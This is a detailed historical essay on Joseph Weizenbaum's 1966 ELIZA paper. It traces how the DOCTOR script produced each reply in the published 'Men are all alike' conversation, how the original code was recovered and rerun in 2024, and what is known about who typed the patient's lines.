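# "Men are all alike": the published ELIZA conversation of 1966, how it was produced and what was made of it

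## The 1966 paper and its sample conversation

ELIZA is a computer program that carries on typed conversations in ordinary language. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it in the mid-1960s, and many people now call it the first chatbot. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) introduced the program in the January issue of the journal *Communications of the ACM*. The article contains a single sample conversation, which opens with the line "Men are all alike." That conversation has become the usual example of an early chatbot and of how readily people see understanding in a machine.

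Strictly, ELIZA is the name of a general program that does nothing until someone gives it a script. A script is a list of keywords, with rules for turning a sentence that contains one of them into a reply. Weizenbaum stressed that the script is data, not part of the program, so a user could swap scripts or change the language of the conversation without changing the program. Scripts in Welsh and German already existed. He named the program after the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* because users could teach it to speak better by adding to its script. He wrote that, like Shaw's Eliza, it could be made to appear more civilized, but he left the relation between appearance and reality to the playwright.

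The script behind the published conversation makes ELIZA answer roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, using the American psychologist Carl Rogers's technique of encouraging the patient to keep talking. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, called this script DOCTOR. Most people who have come across "ELIZA" have seen some copy of DOCTOR, and Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), in *Book cover for Inventing ELIZA*, complain that sixty years of such copies have hidden the difference between the program and the script. They list other scripts from the archives, including one for mathematics tutoring, one for psychiatric research and a parody of Richard Nixon. The 1966 article did little to prevent the confusion, since its appendix gives the DOCTOR script but, as the web page *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* points out, Weizenbaum did not publish the code of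 the program that reads it. An early printout of that code was found only in 2021, among his papers at MIT.

ELIZA ran on an IBM 7094 mainframe under MIT's time-sharing system, CTSS. (Weizenbaum calls it the MAC system, after Project MAC, the military-funded research program that supported his work.) Time-sharing let several people use one computer at once, each with the impression of having it to themselves. Each person sat at a typewriter that could be far from the computer, and the computer typed its answers on the same typewriter. The user pressed the carriage return twice to end a turn, and ELIZA then analysed the text, typed a reply and waited.

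The person at the typewriter never uses a question mark in the published conversation because the time-sharing system treated that character as a command to delete the line, and Weizenbaum told users to avoid it. Users could still ask questions. In the 1967 article, someone asks a later version of ELIZA for the area of a ball and ends the sentence with a full stop. But all fifteen inputs in the 1966 conversation are statements or fragments. The replies have no question marks in the original print either, although eleven of the fifteen are questions. Some online copies add a couple of question marks.

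### The conversation

The conversation has fifteen inputs and fifteen replies. After the opening remark about men, the program typed "IN WHAT WAY", and the patient complained that they are always bugging "us" about something. Asked for a specific example, she said that her boyfriend had made her come, and the program typed this back with the pronouns reversed, as "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". She added that he said she was depressed much of the time, and ELIZA expressed sympathy. She agreed that she was unhappy and said she would like some help. When the program asked what help would mean to her, she said that perhaps she could learn to get along with her mother.

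The program replies to that with "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY", and the patient begins to talk about her parents. She says her mother takes care of her and, when asked who else does, answers "My father." She then says the program is like her father in some ways, and it replies "WHAT RESEMBLANCE DO YOU SEE". In her next three inputs, she says that it is not very aggressive, though she suspects it wants to hide this, that it doesn't argue with her, and that it is afraid of her. Each time, the program turns her remark into a question about why she thinks so or whether it pleases her to think so. She then says her father is afraid of everybody. Asked what else comes to mind when she thinks of him, she answers "Bullies." The program's last reply is a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there, which she had mentioned twelve inputs earlier.

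The conversation reads like a scene from a play. It moves from men in general to one man, then to the family, and ends with what looks like a therapist's insight linking the bullies associated with the father to the boyfriend. Weizenbaum disputed this impression when he reprinted the dialogue in 1967. He wrote that, apart from the last reply, any continuity a reader finds in it is "entirely illusionary", since every other reply responds only to the input directly before it. The last one differs because the program had stored a reworded copy of the boyfriend remark and used it when "Bullies." contained no keyword. The program made this link mechanically, and the reader has to work out how the boyfriend relates to bullies.

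Weizenbaum says almost nothing in the 1966 article about where the conversation came from. He introduces it as "a typical conversation" and adds afterwards that the lines in capitals are the machine's. He does not name the speaker, identify or date the session, or mention whether he chose the exchange from many or edited it. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) still could not name the speaker. Readers have to infer that she is a woman from the "us" and the boyfriend. Weizenbaum calls the user "he" throughout the article, which Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, finds striking even for the time, since the only example seems to involve a woman.

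The printed conversation may not be a complete record of a session. The script in the appendix begins with a greeting, "HOW DO YOU DO. PLEASE TELL ME YOUR PROBLEM", which ELIZA types when it first loads, but the published conversation starts without it. Weizenbaum may have cut the greeting, or the exchange may come from later in a session; nothing in the article shows which.

The description "typical" is also hard to check, because the article includes no other conversation to compare with this one. Weizenbaum's 1967 article suggests a more uneven performance. In it, he conceded that some of the replies are "not very spectacular" even when users follow their instructions, and that the replies quickly get worse when users stop following them.

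According to Weizenbaum, ELIZA works best when users have first been told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. In the 1967 version, first-time users were also to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and stay in the part throughout. If the person who typed "Men are all alike." had similar instructions, the unhappiness may have been acted, and the conversation is weak evidence that anyone confided in the machine.

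### Why a psychiatrist

Weizenbaum needed a kind of conversation in which a partner who knows nothing would not seem stupid, and he thought the psychiatric interview was one of the few. In his example, a patient mentions having gone for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies, "Tell me about boats". The patient carries on, assuming that the request has some purpose and not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

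Weizenbaum was interested in what the speaker contributes to this exchange. The speaker assumes that the partner has a purpose, which may or may not be true, and this assumption lets the speaker go on feeling heard and understood. Speakers then protect that feeling by crediting the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability, though the partner may have none of these. This saves the programmer a great deal of trouble, since the program does not have to store explicit information about the world. Weizenbaum made the same point years later in an interview with Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, which Shrager quotes. He compared the exchange to cocktail parties, where people who have only half followed a remark still give a suitable answer, and he insisted that this was not cheating. Serious discussion needs the same allowance, because nobody can examine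 every sentence completely.

Weizenbaum thought that a speaker would defend the illusion of being understood only up to a point. An odd reply could even raise the partner's standing for a while, as the speaker invented a cleverer reason for it. But if the excuses grew too large or began to contradict each other, the speaker might decide that the partner was not so smart after all.

The script also contains more knowledge than the boat example suggests. One rule responds to "Everybody hates me" by asking whether the patient has anyone in particular in mind. Weizenbaum admits that this rule rests on a specific hypothesis about people, that those who say "everybody" usually mean somebody in particular. He wrote that hypothesis into the script, so a reader who finds the replies shrewd is partly noticing Weizenbaum's own shrewdness.

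### What the paper was for

Weizenbaum opened the article with the saying that to explain is to explain away. Programs in artificial intelligence can dazzle even experienced observers, he wrote, but once someone explains the inner workings in plain language, the magic "crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum said he wanted to change readers' minds about ELIZA in the same way, and added that few programs had ever needed it more. The remark suggests that people were already making too much of the program by the time he wrote.

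Most of the article therefore explains how the program works and how it produced the conversation printed at the start. In the closing discussion, Weizenbaum argues that a good test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what he hears, and that keeping a conversation going proves little. ELIZA fails this test from the start because it discards all its inputs except the few it stores for later use. He imagines an improved version that would notice when a man who has said he is unmarried later mentions his wife, and would guess that he is widowed or divorced. He says that one of the existing program's main objectives was to conceal its lack of understanding, and that a useful successor would have to reveal it.

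The other theme of the discussion is credibility. Weizenbaum proposes experiments in which subjects believe that a person in another room is typing the replies. The experimenter could then study how a script sustains that belief over a long time, how far the program can be degraded before the belief fails, and how much depends on what subjects hear at the start. Other subjects would know they were talking to a machine, and the experimenter would study what they came to believe about it. He reports that some people "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA is not human, and compares this to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. The remark is thin evidence because he gives no count of subjects and no procedure, and in the next sentence he asks what design would make the test more rigorous. Weizenbaum saw "a certain danger"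 in how easily a machine could create an illusion of understanding and so, perhaps, of judgment that deserves trust, as ELIZA had shown, because people were increasingly basing important decisions on computer output.

Jeff Shrager, a cognitive scientist who has studied the program's history for years, bases his reading on these passages. He argues in the subtitle of his paper that the world's first chatbot "was not intended as a chatbot at all". He thinks Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types to them, and that DOCTOR was only the demonstration. He starts from the title of the 1966 article, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine. He then turns to Weizenbaum's first publication, a two-page magazine piece of 1962 called "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent". It describes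 a simple strategy for the board game gomoku, but it is interesting mainly for its account of the players, who thought the moves were spontaneous. Weizenbaum joked there that one could score the author of an "intelligent" program by multiplying the share of observers fooled by the time they stayed fooled. Shrager's best evidence is a signed outline, from the MIT archives, for a paper that Weizenbaum never finished. It sets out experiments with ELIZA, and near the beginning Weizenbaum discusses two people who each feel understood when only a fragment of what they said has got across.

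The older account in McCorduck's history conflicts with this, saying that ELIZA was meant to simulate, or caricature, a Rogerian analyst with a patient. Shrager treats that as hindsight. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, however, which is a greater problem for Shrager's view. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School did use ELIZA, with their own script, to study two-person communication, but MIT used the program mainly for teaching.

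The 1966 article also contains plans that fit badly with the view that ELIZA was purely a research instrument. Weizenbaum hoped for an enlarged ELIZA that would learn from each of the many people it talked to and become "an interesting and even useful conversational partner". That is close to what people now mean by a chatbot, a word which, as Shrager notes, dates only from the 1990s. The subtitle of Shrager's paper goes further than the evidence, but he is more careful in the body, where he presents the platform reading as a hypothesis and allows that ELIZA was "barely" a chatbot. This more careful claim is well supported, because Weizenbaum was studying the person at the typewriter at least as much as he was building a machine to talk to.

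## How the program produced each reply

A reader can work out thirteen of the fifteen replies by hand from the 1966 article, because Weizenbaum described the algorithm step by step and printed the whole DOCTOR script. The replies to inputs 11 and 15 depend on details that he left out or left vague. Those details are in the recovered code, which is an earlier version of the program than the one in the article.

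Anthony Hay, a programmer on the ELIZA Archaeology team, rebuilt the program from the article before the code was found. He then revised his version to fit the code, as he explains in *Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 ELIZA recreated in C++*. A browser version on ELIZA Archaeology's *Try ELIZA* replays the published conversation and can display the steps behind the latest reply. The team believes its replies match those of the 1966 program exactly, but nobody can fully test this because the code of the 1966 version is still missing.

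### From input to reply

ELIZA reads the input from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary that it has built from the script. To make this fast, Weizenbaum used a hash, which turns the letters of a word into a number. "Always", for example, gives 14, so ELIZA compares it only with the keywords in slot 14 of a 128-slot table. There are never more than two keywords in a slot. Most words in a sentence are not keywords, and ELIZA can often rule them out in less time than it takes to find a keyword.

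ELIZA also swaps words during this scan. The script entry for MY begins `MY = YOUR`, so "my" becomes YOUR wherever it occurs. Similarly, "I" and "me" become YOU, "you" becomes I, and "am" becomes ARE. The swap takes no account of grammar, so "You are afraid of me" turns into I ARE AFRAID OF YOU, and the template for the reply later supplies the AM. ELIZA makes the swaps before it applies the rules, so the rules listed under the keyword I are written to match the word YOU. An entry with no rules, such as `ME = YOU`, causes a swap but does not make "me" a keyword.

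If ELIZA has already found a keyword when it reaches a comma or period, it discards everything after the punctuation mark. If it has not, it discards everything up to and including the mark and continues with the remaining text. It therefore transforms only one phrase or sentence, and keywords in the discarded text have no effect, however high their rank.

ELIZA uses rank to choose between keywords when the surviving phrase contains several. In DOCTOR the word COMPUTER has rank 50, ALIKE and LIKE have 10, MY has 2 and ALWAYS has 1. Keywords without a number, including I and YOU, have rank 0. ELIZA keeps the keywords it finds on a list called the keystack. A new keyword goes on top if it outranks every keyword before it, and otherwise goes to the bottom, so ELIZA chooses the earlier keyword when two tie for the highest rank.

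ELIZA then tries the winning keyword's decomposition rules in order until one matches. Weizenbaum's example is the rule `(0 YOU 0 ME)`, in which 0 stands for any number of words, including none. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into four numbered parts:

1. It seems that
2. you
3. hate
4. me

The reassembly rule `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)` drops part 1, puts part 3 in place of the number and produces "What makes you think I hate you". Any other number in a decomposition rule fixes the number of words, so `(0 YOU 1 ME)` also matches this sentence but fails on "It seems you hate and love me". (For simplicity, the example leaves out the pronoun swap. The equivalent rule in DOCTOR is `(0 I 0 YOU)`.)

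A decomposition rule can also accept any one of several words. `(*WANT NEED)` matches either word, and `(/FAMILY)` matches any word that the script tags as family. The tagged words are mother, father, mom, dad, sister, brother, wife and children. Husband and boyfriend are not tagged.

Each decomposition rule usually has several reassembly rules. ELIZA uses them in order, one per match, and starts again after the last. It records its place by putting a number into the rule list itself. This rotation keeps a patient who repeats herself from getting the same answer twice in a row, and it also means that a reply can depend on how often the same rule has matched before.

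### Borrowed rules, PRE and NEWKEY

Three special forms complete the rule system. The simplest is an equals sign followed by a keyword, which directs ELIZA to that keyword's rules. The whole entry for HOW is `(HOW (=WHAT))`, so "how" is handled like "what" without a second copy of the rules. The form can also appear in place of a reassembly rule, and ELIZA then uses the other keyword's rules only when it reaches that item in its rotation. In Weizenbaum's example, "Am I sick" can produce either "Do you believe you are sick" or, through WHAT, "Why do you ask".

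PRE rewrites the text before sending it to another keyword's rules. DOCTOR needs PRE for "I'm" and "you're", which the scan treats as single words.

NEWKEY abandons the current keyword and takes the next one from the keystack. This is useful for LIKE, whose first rule matches only comparisons, with AM, IS, ARE or WAS somewhere before LIKE. "I like my father" contains none of these words, so the rule fails, and the only other rule under LIKE is NEWKEY. ELIZA then tries I, although MY has a higher rank, because MY came after LIKE in the sentence and went to the bottom of the stack. The reply is "YOU SAY YOU LIKE YOUR FATHER". Weizenbaum acknowledged that the stack is not strictly in order of rank but thought the order useful anyway.

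*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) lists PRE, NEWKEY and the keystack among the features missing from the recovered code, which can borrow rules only in place of a decomposition rule. Hay (2024) dates that code to March 1965 and concludes that Weizenbaum added PRE and NEWKEY before he submitted the article in September. By Hay's count, two keywords in the printed script use PRE, five use NEWKEY and ten borrow rules in place of a reassembly rule.

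### The fifteen inputs

The table shows how the printed script applies to the published conversation. The decomposition rules are copied unchanged from the script, so they refer to the text as it reads after the pronouns have been swapped.

| Input | Winning keyword (rank) | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ALIKE (10) | `(=DIT)`, then `(0)` | Gives the first reply on DIT's list |
| 2 | ALWAYS (1) | `(0)` | Asks for an example, using none of the patient's words |
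| 3 | MY (2) | `(0 YOUR 0)` | Drops "Well,", echoes the rest and stores a memory |
| 4 | I'M (0) | `(0 YOU'RE 0)` with PRE, then I's rule for SAD, UNHAPPY, DEPRESSED or SICK | Expresses sympathy and inserts DEPRESSED |
| 5 | I (0) | The same rule of I | Drops "It's true." and gives the second reply on the list, with UNHAPPY |
| 6 | I (0) | `(0 YOU (*WANT NEED) 0)` | Drops the words after the comma and asks about SOME HELP |
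| 7 | MY (2) | `(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)` | Gives the first family reply and stores a memory |
| 8 | MY (2) | The same family rule | Gives the second family reply and stores a memory |
| 9 | MY (2) | The same family rule | Gives the third family reply and stores a memory |
| 10 | LIKE (10) | `(0 (*AM IS ARE WAS) 0 LIKE 0)`, then `(=DIT)` | Gives the second reply on DIT's list |
| 11 | YOU (0) | `(0 I ARE 0)` | Drops everything from "but" and questions the rest |
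| 12 | YOU (0) | `(0 I 0 YOU)` | Asks why the patient thinks so |
| 13 | YOU (0) | `(0 I ARE 0)` | Gives the second reply on the list used at input 11 |
| 14 | MY (2) | The same family rule | Gives the fourth family reply and stores a memory |
| 15 | None | Memory rule | Returns the memory stored at input 3 |

None of the fifteen inputs sets off NEWKEY. Every reply except the last follows from the highest-ranking keyword in a single phrase.

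**Input 1.** "Men are all alike." contains two keywords, ARE and ALIKE. ELIZA follows ALIKE, which has the higher rank, 10. ARE would have produced "DID YOU THINK THEY MIGHT NOT BE ALL ALIKE". ALIKE sends ELIZA to the rules of DIT, a made-up keyword that nobody is likely to type. Weizenbaum used DIT to hold a list of questions about resemblance shared by ALIKE, SAME and LIKE. The first is "IN WHAT WAY". The second is the question about resemblance that ELIZA types nine inputs later, when the patient compares it to her father. That question is in a sense a response to the comparison, since Weizenbaum wrote the list for comparisons, but ELIZA typed it instead of "IN WHAT WAY" only because it had already used that reply on the remark about men.

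**Input 3.** ELIZA has found no keyword when it reaches the comma, so it discards "Well,". It then swaps "my" for YOUR and "me" for YOU. MY is the only keyword left, and its family rule fails because the script does not tag "boyfriend" as family. The next rule, `(0 YOUR 0)`, matches anything that contains YOUR, and its first reassembly rule, `(YOUR 3)`, returns the patient's own clause with those two words changed.

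**Inputs 4 and 5.** The scan first changes "I'm" to YOU'RE. The decomposition rule splits the text at that word, leaving DEPRESSED MUCH OF THE TIME as part 3. PRE then rebuilds the text as YOU ARE followed by part 3, and ELIZA passes this to the rules for the keyword I. One of those rules matches text with DEPRESSED somewhere after YOU ARE.

PRE keeps only part 3, so "He says" is lost when the sentence is rebuilt. The patient had reported her boyfriend's opinion of her, and ELIZA says it is sorry to hear that she is depressed, as though the opinion were a fact. The reply comes from a template with no place for who said what, though it reads as kindness or a therapist's tact.

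Input 5 matches the same rule for the keyword I and gets the next reply on its list, which asks whether coming here will help the patient not to be unhappy. The phrase "coming here" is stock wording in the script. It seems to repeat her words from input 3, where she said that her boyfriend made her come here, but ELIZA would have typed it even if she had never mentioned him.

**The family replies.** Inputs 7, 8, 9 and 14 all match `(0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0)`, and ELIZA gives the four replies in the order the script lists them. The first asks for more about the family, and the second asks who else in the family does what part 5 describes. The third only repeats the relative, and the fourth asks what else comes to mind when the patient thinks of that relative.

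This order suits the conversation very well. The reply that uses part 5 needs some words after the word for the relative, and input 8, "My mother takes care of me.", supplies them. Input 7 ends with "my mother", so the same reply would have been the fragment "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY". At input 14 the fourth reply invites free association, and the answer is "Bullies." If there had been one fewer family remark before input 14, ELIZA would have typed only "YOUR FATHER". Weizenbaum's statement that each reply except the last responds only to the input before it is therefore true of the words ELIZA picks up, but the choice of template also depends on earlier turns.

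Input 14 also contains a tie. MY and EVERYBODY both have rank 2, and MY wins because it comes first. Had EVERYBODY won, ELIZA would have answered "REALLY, EVERYBODY", the first item on the list that EVERYBODY borrows from EVERYONE. (Elsewhere in the article Weizenbaum gives MY a rank of 5 to illustrate the format, but the printed script has 2.)

**Input 11.** The patient says that the program is not very aggressive, but that she thinks it doesn't want her to notice that. ELIZA answers only the first half. By the published description, it should have kept the whole sentence, because the sentence has no comma and the article lists only the comma and the period as delimiters. Part 4 of `(0 I ARE 0)` would then have run to the end of the sentence, and the reply would have been "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE BUT YOU THINK I DON'T WANT YOU TO NOTICE THAT".

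The recovered code resolves the discrepancy. A line that Jeff Shrager quotes on *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* tests whether a word is a period, a comma or BUT, so "but" cuts the text just as punctuation does. The printed reply is good evidence that the later version did the same, since no rule in the printed script would otherwise drop the second half. Weizenbaum seems to have left this detail out of the article.

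### "Bullies." and the counting mechanism

Whenever MY is the winning keyword, ELIZA copies the text, applies one of four memory rules to the copy and stores the result before it replies. Each rule splits the text at YOUR and puts a stock opening before what follows. The openings are "LETS DISCUSS FURTHER WHY YOUR", "EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR", "BUT YOUR" and "DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR". ELIZA keeps the stored sentences in a queue and takes out the oldest first.

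When an input has no keyword, as with "Bullies.", ELIZA replies with either a stock remark from the script's NONE entry, such as "PLEASE GO ON", or a stored sentence. According to the article, it uses a stored sentence if the queue holding them is not empty and "a certain counting mechanism is in a particular state". Weizenbaum does not explain the mechanism or the state.

Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, recalls his disappointment at this passage. He wanted to see exactly what people saw in 1966, which seemed impossible with an unknown counter and a partly random memory. He learned from the recovered code that the counter is a variable called LIMIT, which runs from 1 to 4 and then starts again. If LIMIT is 4 when an input has no keyword, ELIZA types the oldest stored sentence in the queue, if there is one, and removes it.

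The Critical Code Studies Working Group's annotated transcription of the code shows that LIMIT starts at 1 and advances at each input. It reaches 4, the value at which a recall is due, at inputs 3, 7, 11 and 15. Inputs 3, 7 and 11 all contain keywords, so ELIZA did not recall a memory. Input 15, "Bullies.", is the first with no keyword, and it happens to fall on one of these turns. If it had come one turn earlier or later, ELIZA would have replied with the first stock remark in the NONE entry, "I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY", instead of the recalled memory that ends the conversation.

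By then the queue held five sentences, one from each input for which MY had been the chosen keyword. ELIZA used the boyfriend sentence because it was the oldest. If it had used the newest, it would have repeated the patient's remark that her father is afraid of everybody, one turn after she made it. The second-oldest would have been a worse reply, because ELIZA made it from input 7, where only "mother" follows "my", so it could only have been a fragment such as "EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR MOTHER". The word "bullies" did not affect the choice, and ELIZA would have given the same reply to "Tuesday."

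ELIZA chooses among the four memory rules by hashing the last word of the input, as Hay found in the code, although the article says the choice is random. Input 3 ends in "here" and the printed reply uses the fourth rule, so "here" must have led to that rule. Weizenbaum may have used "randomly" in a loose sense, because when he describes the keyword dictionary he writes "randomized" and explains it as "hashed". Nothing in the procedure is random, so anyone who types the same inputs into the same freshly loaded script will always get the same replies.

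The code that shows how the counter works is older than the program in the article, so Weizenbaum could have changed the counter in between. The published conversation fits the older code, but this is only mild evidence that the counter stayed the same, since an input picked at random has a one in four chance of falling on a recall turn.

The trace also suggests that the published exchange starts at the beginning of a session, which the missing greeting had left in doubt. ELIZA takes the first reply from each list the first time it uses that list. The oldest memory in the queue comes from input 3, and LIMIT has the right value at input 15 if the count begins with "Men are all alike." A freshly loaded script would produce all of this. Weizenbaum probably omitted nothing before the first line except the greeting, unless he assembled the exchange himself, in which case he followed his own rules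 closely.

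## Rerunning the conversation, and who typed the patient's lines

Working through the rules by hand shows what ELIZA should have typed. Since December 2024 it has also been possible to run the recovered code on a simulated IBM 7094 and compare its replies with the printed ones. The rerun removes most of the doubt about ELIZA's lines, which are printed in capitals. It doesn't show who typed the patient's lines, and the best evidence about that comes from the archive that held the code.

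### The printout in box eight

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in MAD-SLIP, which combines the programming language MAD with SLIP, his own library of list-handling routines. Jeff Shrager wanted the original code for a family tree of ELIZA programs he was compiling. The pandemic ruled out a trip to MIT, so the archivist Myles Crowley opened the boxes for him under an overhead camera during a video call. Shrager described the call in *The History and Mystery Of Eliza*, a July 2022 episode of the podcast CoRecursive. The catalogue listed box eight only as "computer conversations", but the box's first folder held a printout of the program with a DOCTOR script attached. Weizenbaum's estate then let Shrager release the code into the public domain.

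The search probably took place in 2021. Shrager called it recent in his announcement on *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, which he signed on 23 May 2021, and Lane and colleagues also give 2021. In the podcast he put the original work "two years ago", which would mean 2020, but he was probably rounding. The announcement is more reliable because he wrote it soon after the search.

The first find lacked the two functions that match an input against a decomposition rule and assemble the reply, which Shrager calls the heart of ELIZA. He said in the podcast that he and his colleagues had found both a month earlier, on a return visit to the archive. Lane and colleagues mention a return visit in 2023, when Shrager and the digital humanities scholar David Berry found more of the SLIP code, so there was probably more than one return visit.

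### Getting the program to run

Rupert Lane, an enthusiast for early operating systems, took on the job of running the code. He did not need the original computer, because David Pitts had already written software that imitates a 7094 and got CTSS running on it in the early 2000s.

The main ELIZA program is only about 230 lines long, but with the supporting routines the printout came to 53 pages and about 2,600 lines, most of them without comments. Text-recognition software could not handle the faded print and heavily abbreviated code, so Anthony Hay and Arthur Schwarz typed most of it by hand. Lane then ran each file through the compiler, which helped him find typing mistakes.

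Three functions were still missing. One turned binary numbers into characters, and a routine in the CTSS library could replace it. Another seems to add the contents of one list to the front of a second list, and the team wrote a new version based on what they knew of SLIP in Fortran. The third, LETTER, was in neither the manuals nor the archive. The team worked out from the surrounding code that LETTER sorted characters into 14 classes, with digits in one class and the comma in another, and wrote a function that did this.

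The program then compiled and read one of the draft scripts, but it printed only "DOCTOR PLEASE TYPEWR PROBLE" as its greeting. These look like the remains of a longer greeting from another of the team's sessions, in which ELIZA introduces itself as the doctor and asks the patient to sit down at the typewriter. Only the words of six letters or more remained, each cut to six, the number of characters that fit in one unit of the 7094's memory. The program crashed when Lane entered "Men are all alike."

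Lane and colleagues traced the crash to a missing zero in a low-level routine for reading input. They do not say whether the zero was missing from the printout or was lost in transcription. Once it was restored and the last problems were fixed, Lane announced on 21 December 2024 that ELIZA was running again on CTSS. By the team's count, 96% of the running code is original.

They left one bug unfixed. This version can crash if the user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", because SLIP treats the number as a memory address. Fixing this would have meant changing the core code, and the team preferred authenticity to reliability. The bug doesn't affect the published conversation, which contains no numbers.

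### The test

The printout includes two early drafts of DOCTOR, named .TAPE.100 and .TAPE.102, both simpler than the script in the 1966 article. The team had no conversation known to come from either draft, so they could not check the drafts' replies. They instead used the published script, whose replies they could compare with the published conversation. Before loading it, they corrected apparent typos, such as lines that seem to have been printed twice at the folds in the paper.

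Lane and colleagues report two differences from the published conversation. At input 4, "He says I'm depressed much of the time," the program printed "PRE" and a string of meaningless characters, and might then crash a few turns later. When they changed "I'm" to "I am", it produced the published reply. At input 10, where the patient compares the program to her father, it printed "= DIT" instead of the question about what resemblance she saw. All the other replies matched, so the recovered code produced 14 of the 15 published replies, with one input reworded.

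Both failures occur because the recovered code lacks features that Weizenbaum had not yet added. It has no PRE, the form that handles "I'm", so it treats the instruction as words to print. The meaningless characters probably appear because the program tries to print the two lists that follow PRE in the script.

The failure at input 10 comes from where the script puts the instruction to borrow from DIT. The recovered code can follow that instruction when it replaces a decomposition rule, as at input 1, so "IN WHAT WAY" came out correctly. At input 10 it replaces a reassembly rule, and the code prints the instruction instead of following it.

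Rewording input 4 also made the next reply match, because inputs 4 and 5 draw on the same list. If input 4 had failed, ELIZA would still have been at the first item and would have answered "I am unhappy" with "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY". So with every input exactly as printed, the program would have matched at most 12 of the 15 replies, assuming it did not crash first.

These failures are not evidence against the printed replies, because the team was running a 1966 script on a program that Hay dates to March 1965, and Weizenbaum may never have used the two together. A complete test would need the 1966 program, but Berry and colleagues, who count at least five major versions of ELIZA, have not found the code of the later ones. They suspect that some of it may survive on CTSS backup tapes.

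The most impressive matches are at inputs 11 and 15, where the article alone does not account for the replies. The reply to "Bullies." depends on the counter, the queue and the choice of memory rule, and if Weizenbaum had made it up, it would be very unlikely to agree with all three.

The team's account of the work also appeared in the *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing* in April 2025. Lane and colleagues changed the title's description of CTSS from "the world's first time sharing system" to "one of the world's first". The new abstract describes the same restoration but no new test of the conversation.

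The rerun is good evidence that the rules produce the printed replies from the printed inputs. But it doesn't show who typed those inputs, because ELIZA would give the same replies to an unhappy visitor as to a programmer with a prepared list. Someone could have typed the conversation several times, changing a line whenever the reply was dull, and published only the last attempt. If that attempt started with a freshly loaded script, a rerun would reproduce it as well as it would a spontaneous conversation.

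The recovered code made it easy to adjust the script between attempts. Typing a plus sign opened a teaching mode, which Weizenbaum barely mentions in the 1966 article, where the user could add a rule, replace a reply or change a keyword's rank before returning to the conversation. Lane and colleagues tried this with a new keyword, HI. At first "hi to all my friends" produced "YOUR FRIENDS", because MY had the higher rank. After they raised HI to rank 9, the same words produced "GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS". There is no evidence that Weizenbaum tuned DOCTOR to suit the published conversation, but rerunning the conversation would not reveal it if he had, because the finished script would still produce the published replies.

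### The woman in the conversation

In his articles of 1966 and 1967, Weizenbaum calls the person at the typewriter only "the user", but the idea that she was a young woman is as old as the conversation. The Eliza Archaeology project found that A. Weil called her a "distraught young lady" in a 1965 magazine article, and that a 1966 progress report from Project MAC called her a "young lady". In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum introduced the exchange as a "conversation between a young lady and Eliza playing doctor" and said that it illustrates the Rogerian technique and how the program works. He gave no name or date, and an example he wrote himself would have illustrated both points just as well.

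Later writers have given the patient more of an identity. *Eliza, Part 1*, a 2011 blog post, calls the exchange a "record" of a conversation with a young woman, and the reprint in Lapham's Quarterly's *Talking Cure* labels her lines "Client". Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* opens in Cambridge in 1966, where "Joe" shows a woman to a terminal, tells her to ask whatever she likes, and watches her type "Men are all alike." The scene cannot have happened in 1966, because the conversation was in print by that January and an earlier version dates from March 1965. None of these descriptions is evidence about who typed the lines.

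The March version is among Weizenbaum's papers at MIT. The Eliza Archaeology project compared part of it with later versions and found that, in that part, the patient's words had changed but ELIZA's replies had not. The table shows what the patient says after ELIZA's reply about being sorry to hear that she is depressed, and then after its question about whether coming here will help.

| Version | On being unhappy | On whether coming here will help |
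|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1965, MIT archive | He's right. I am unhappy. | Perhaps I could learn to get along with father. |
| 1965, and Project MAC report of 1966 | he's right. i am unhappy | i need some help, that much is clear |
| January 1966 article | It's true. I am unhappy. | I need some help, that much seems certain. |

Some of these changes could not have affected the replies, so Weizenbaum could have made them by hand. Under the published rules, ELIZA discards both "He's right." and "It's true." because neither contains a keyword. It also drops whatever follows the comma after "help".

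The line about getting along with father comes one turn later in the published version and ends "with my mother", which produces "TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY". The family rule needs the word "my", so the March wording could not have produced that reply under the printed script. Someone must have either typed the new line into the program or worked out the new reply from the script.

The March version does not mention a mother, yet the ending of the published conversation depends on the two lines about her. Without those lines, ELIZA would have reached only the second family reply by the time the patient says that her father is afraid of everybody. It would have asked "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY IS AFRAID OF EVERYBODY", which does not lead naturally to "Bullies." If the patient had said "Bullies." anyway, it would have been input 13, when the counter would have prevented ELIZA from recalling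 the boyfriend. Someone may have kept trying new lines until the conversation ended well, or the lines may come from another session that happened to go better.

The team might also learn something about the draft scripts from the March version. It already contains "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED", although Hay dates the recovered code, which cannot use PRE, to the same month. Either the drafts handled "I'm" another way or the patient's line was worded differently then. Running the March inputs on the two drafts would be a natural next experiment, but Lane and colleagues do not report trying it.

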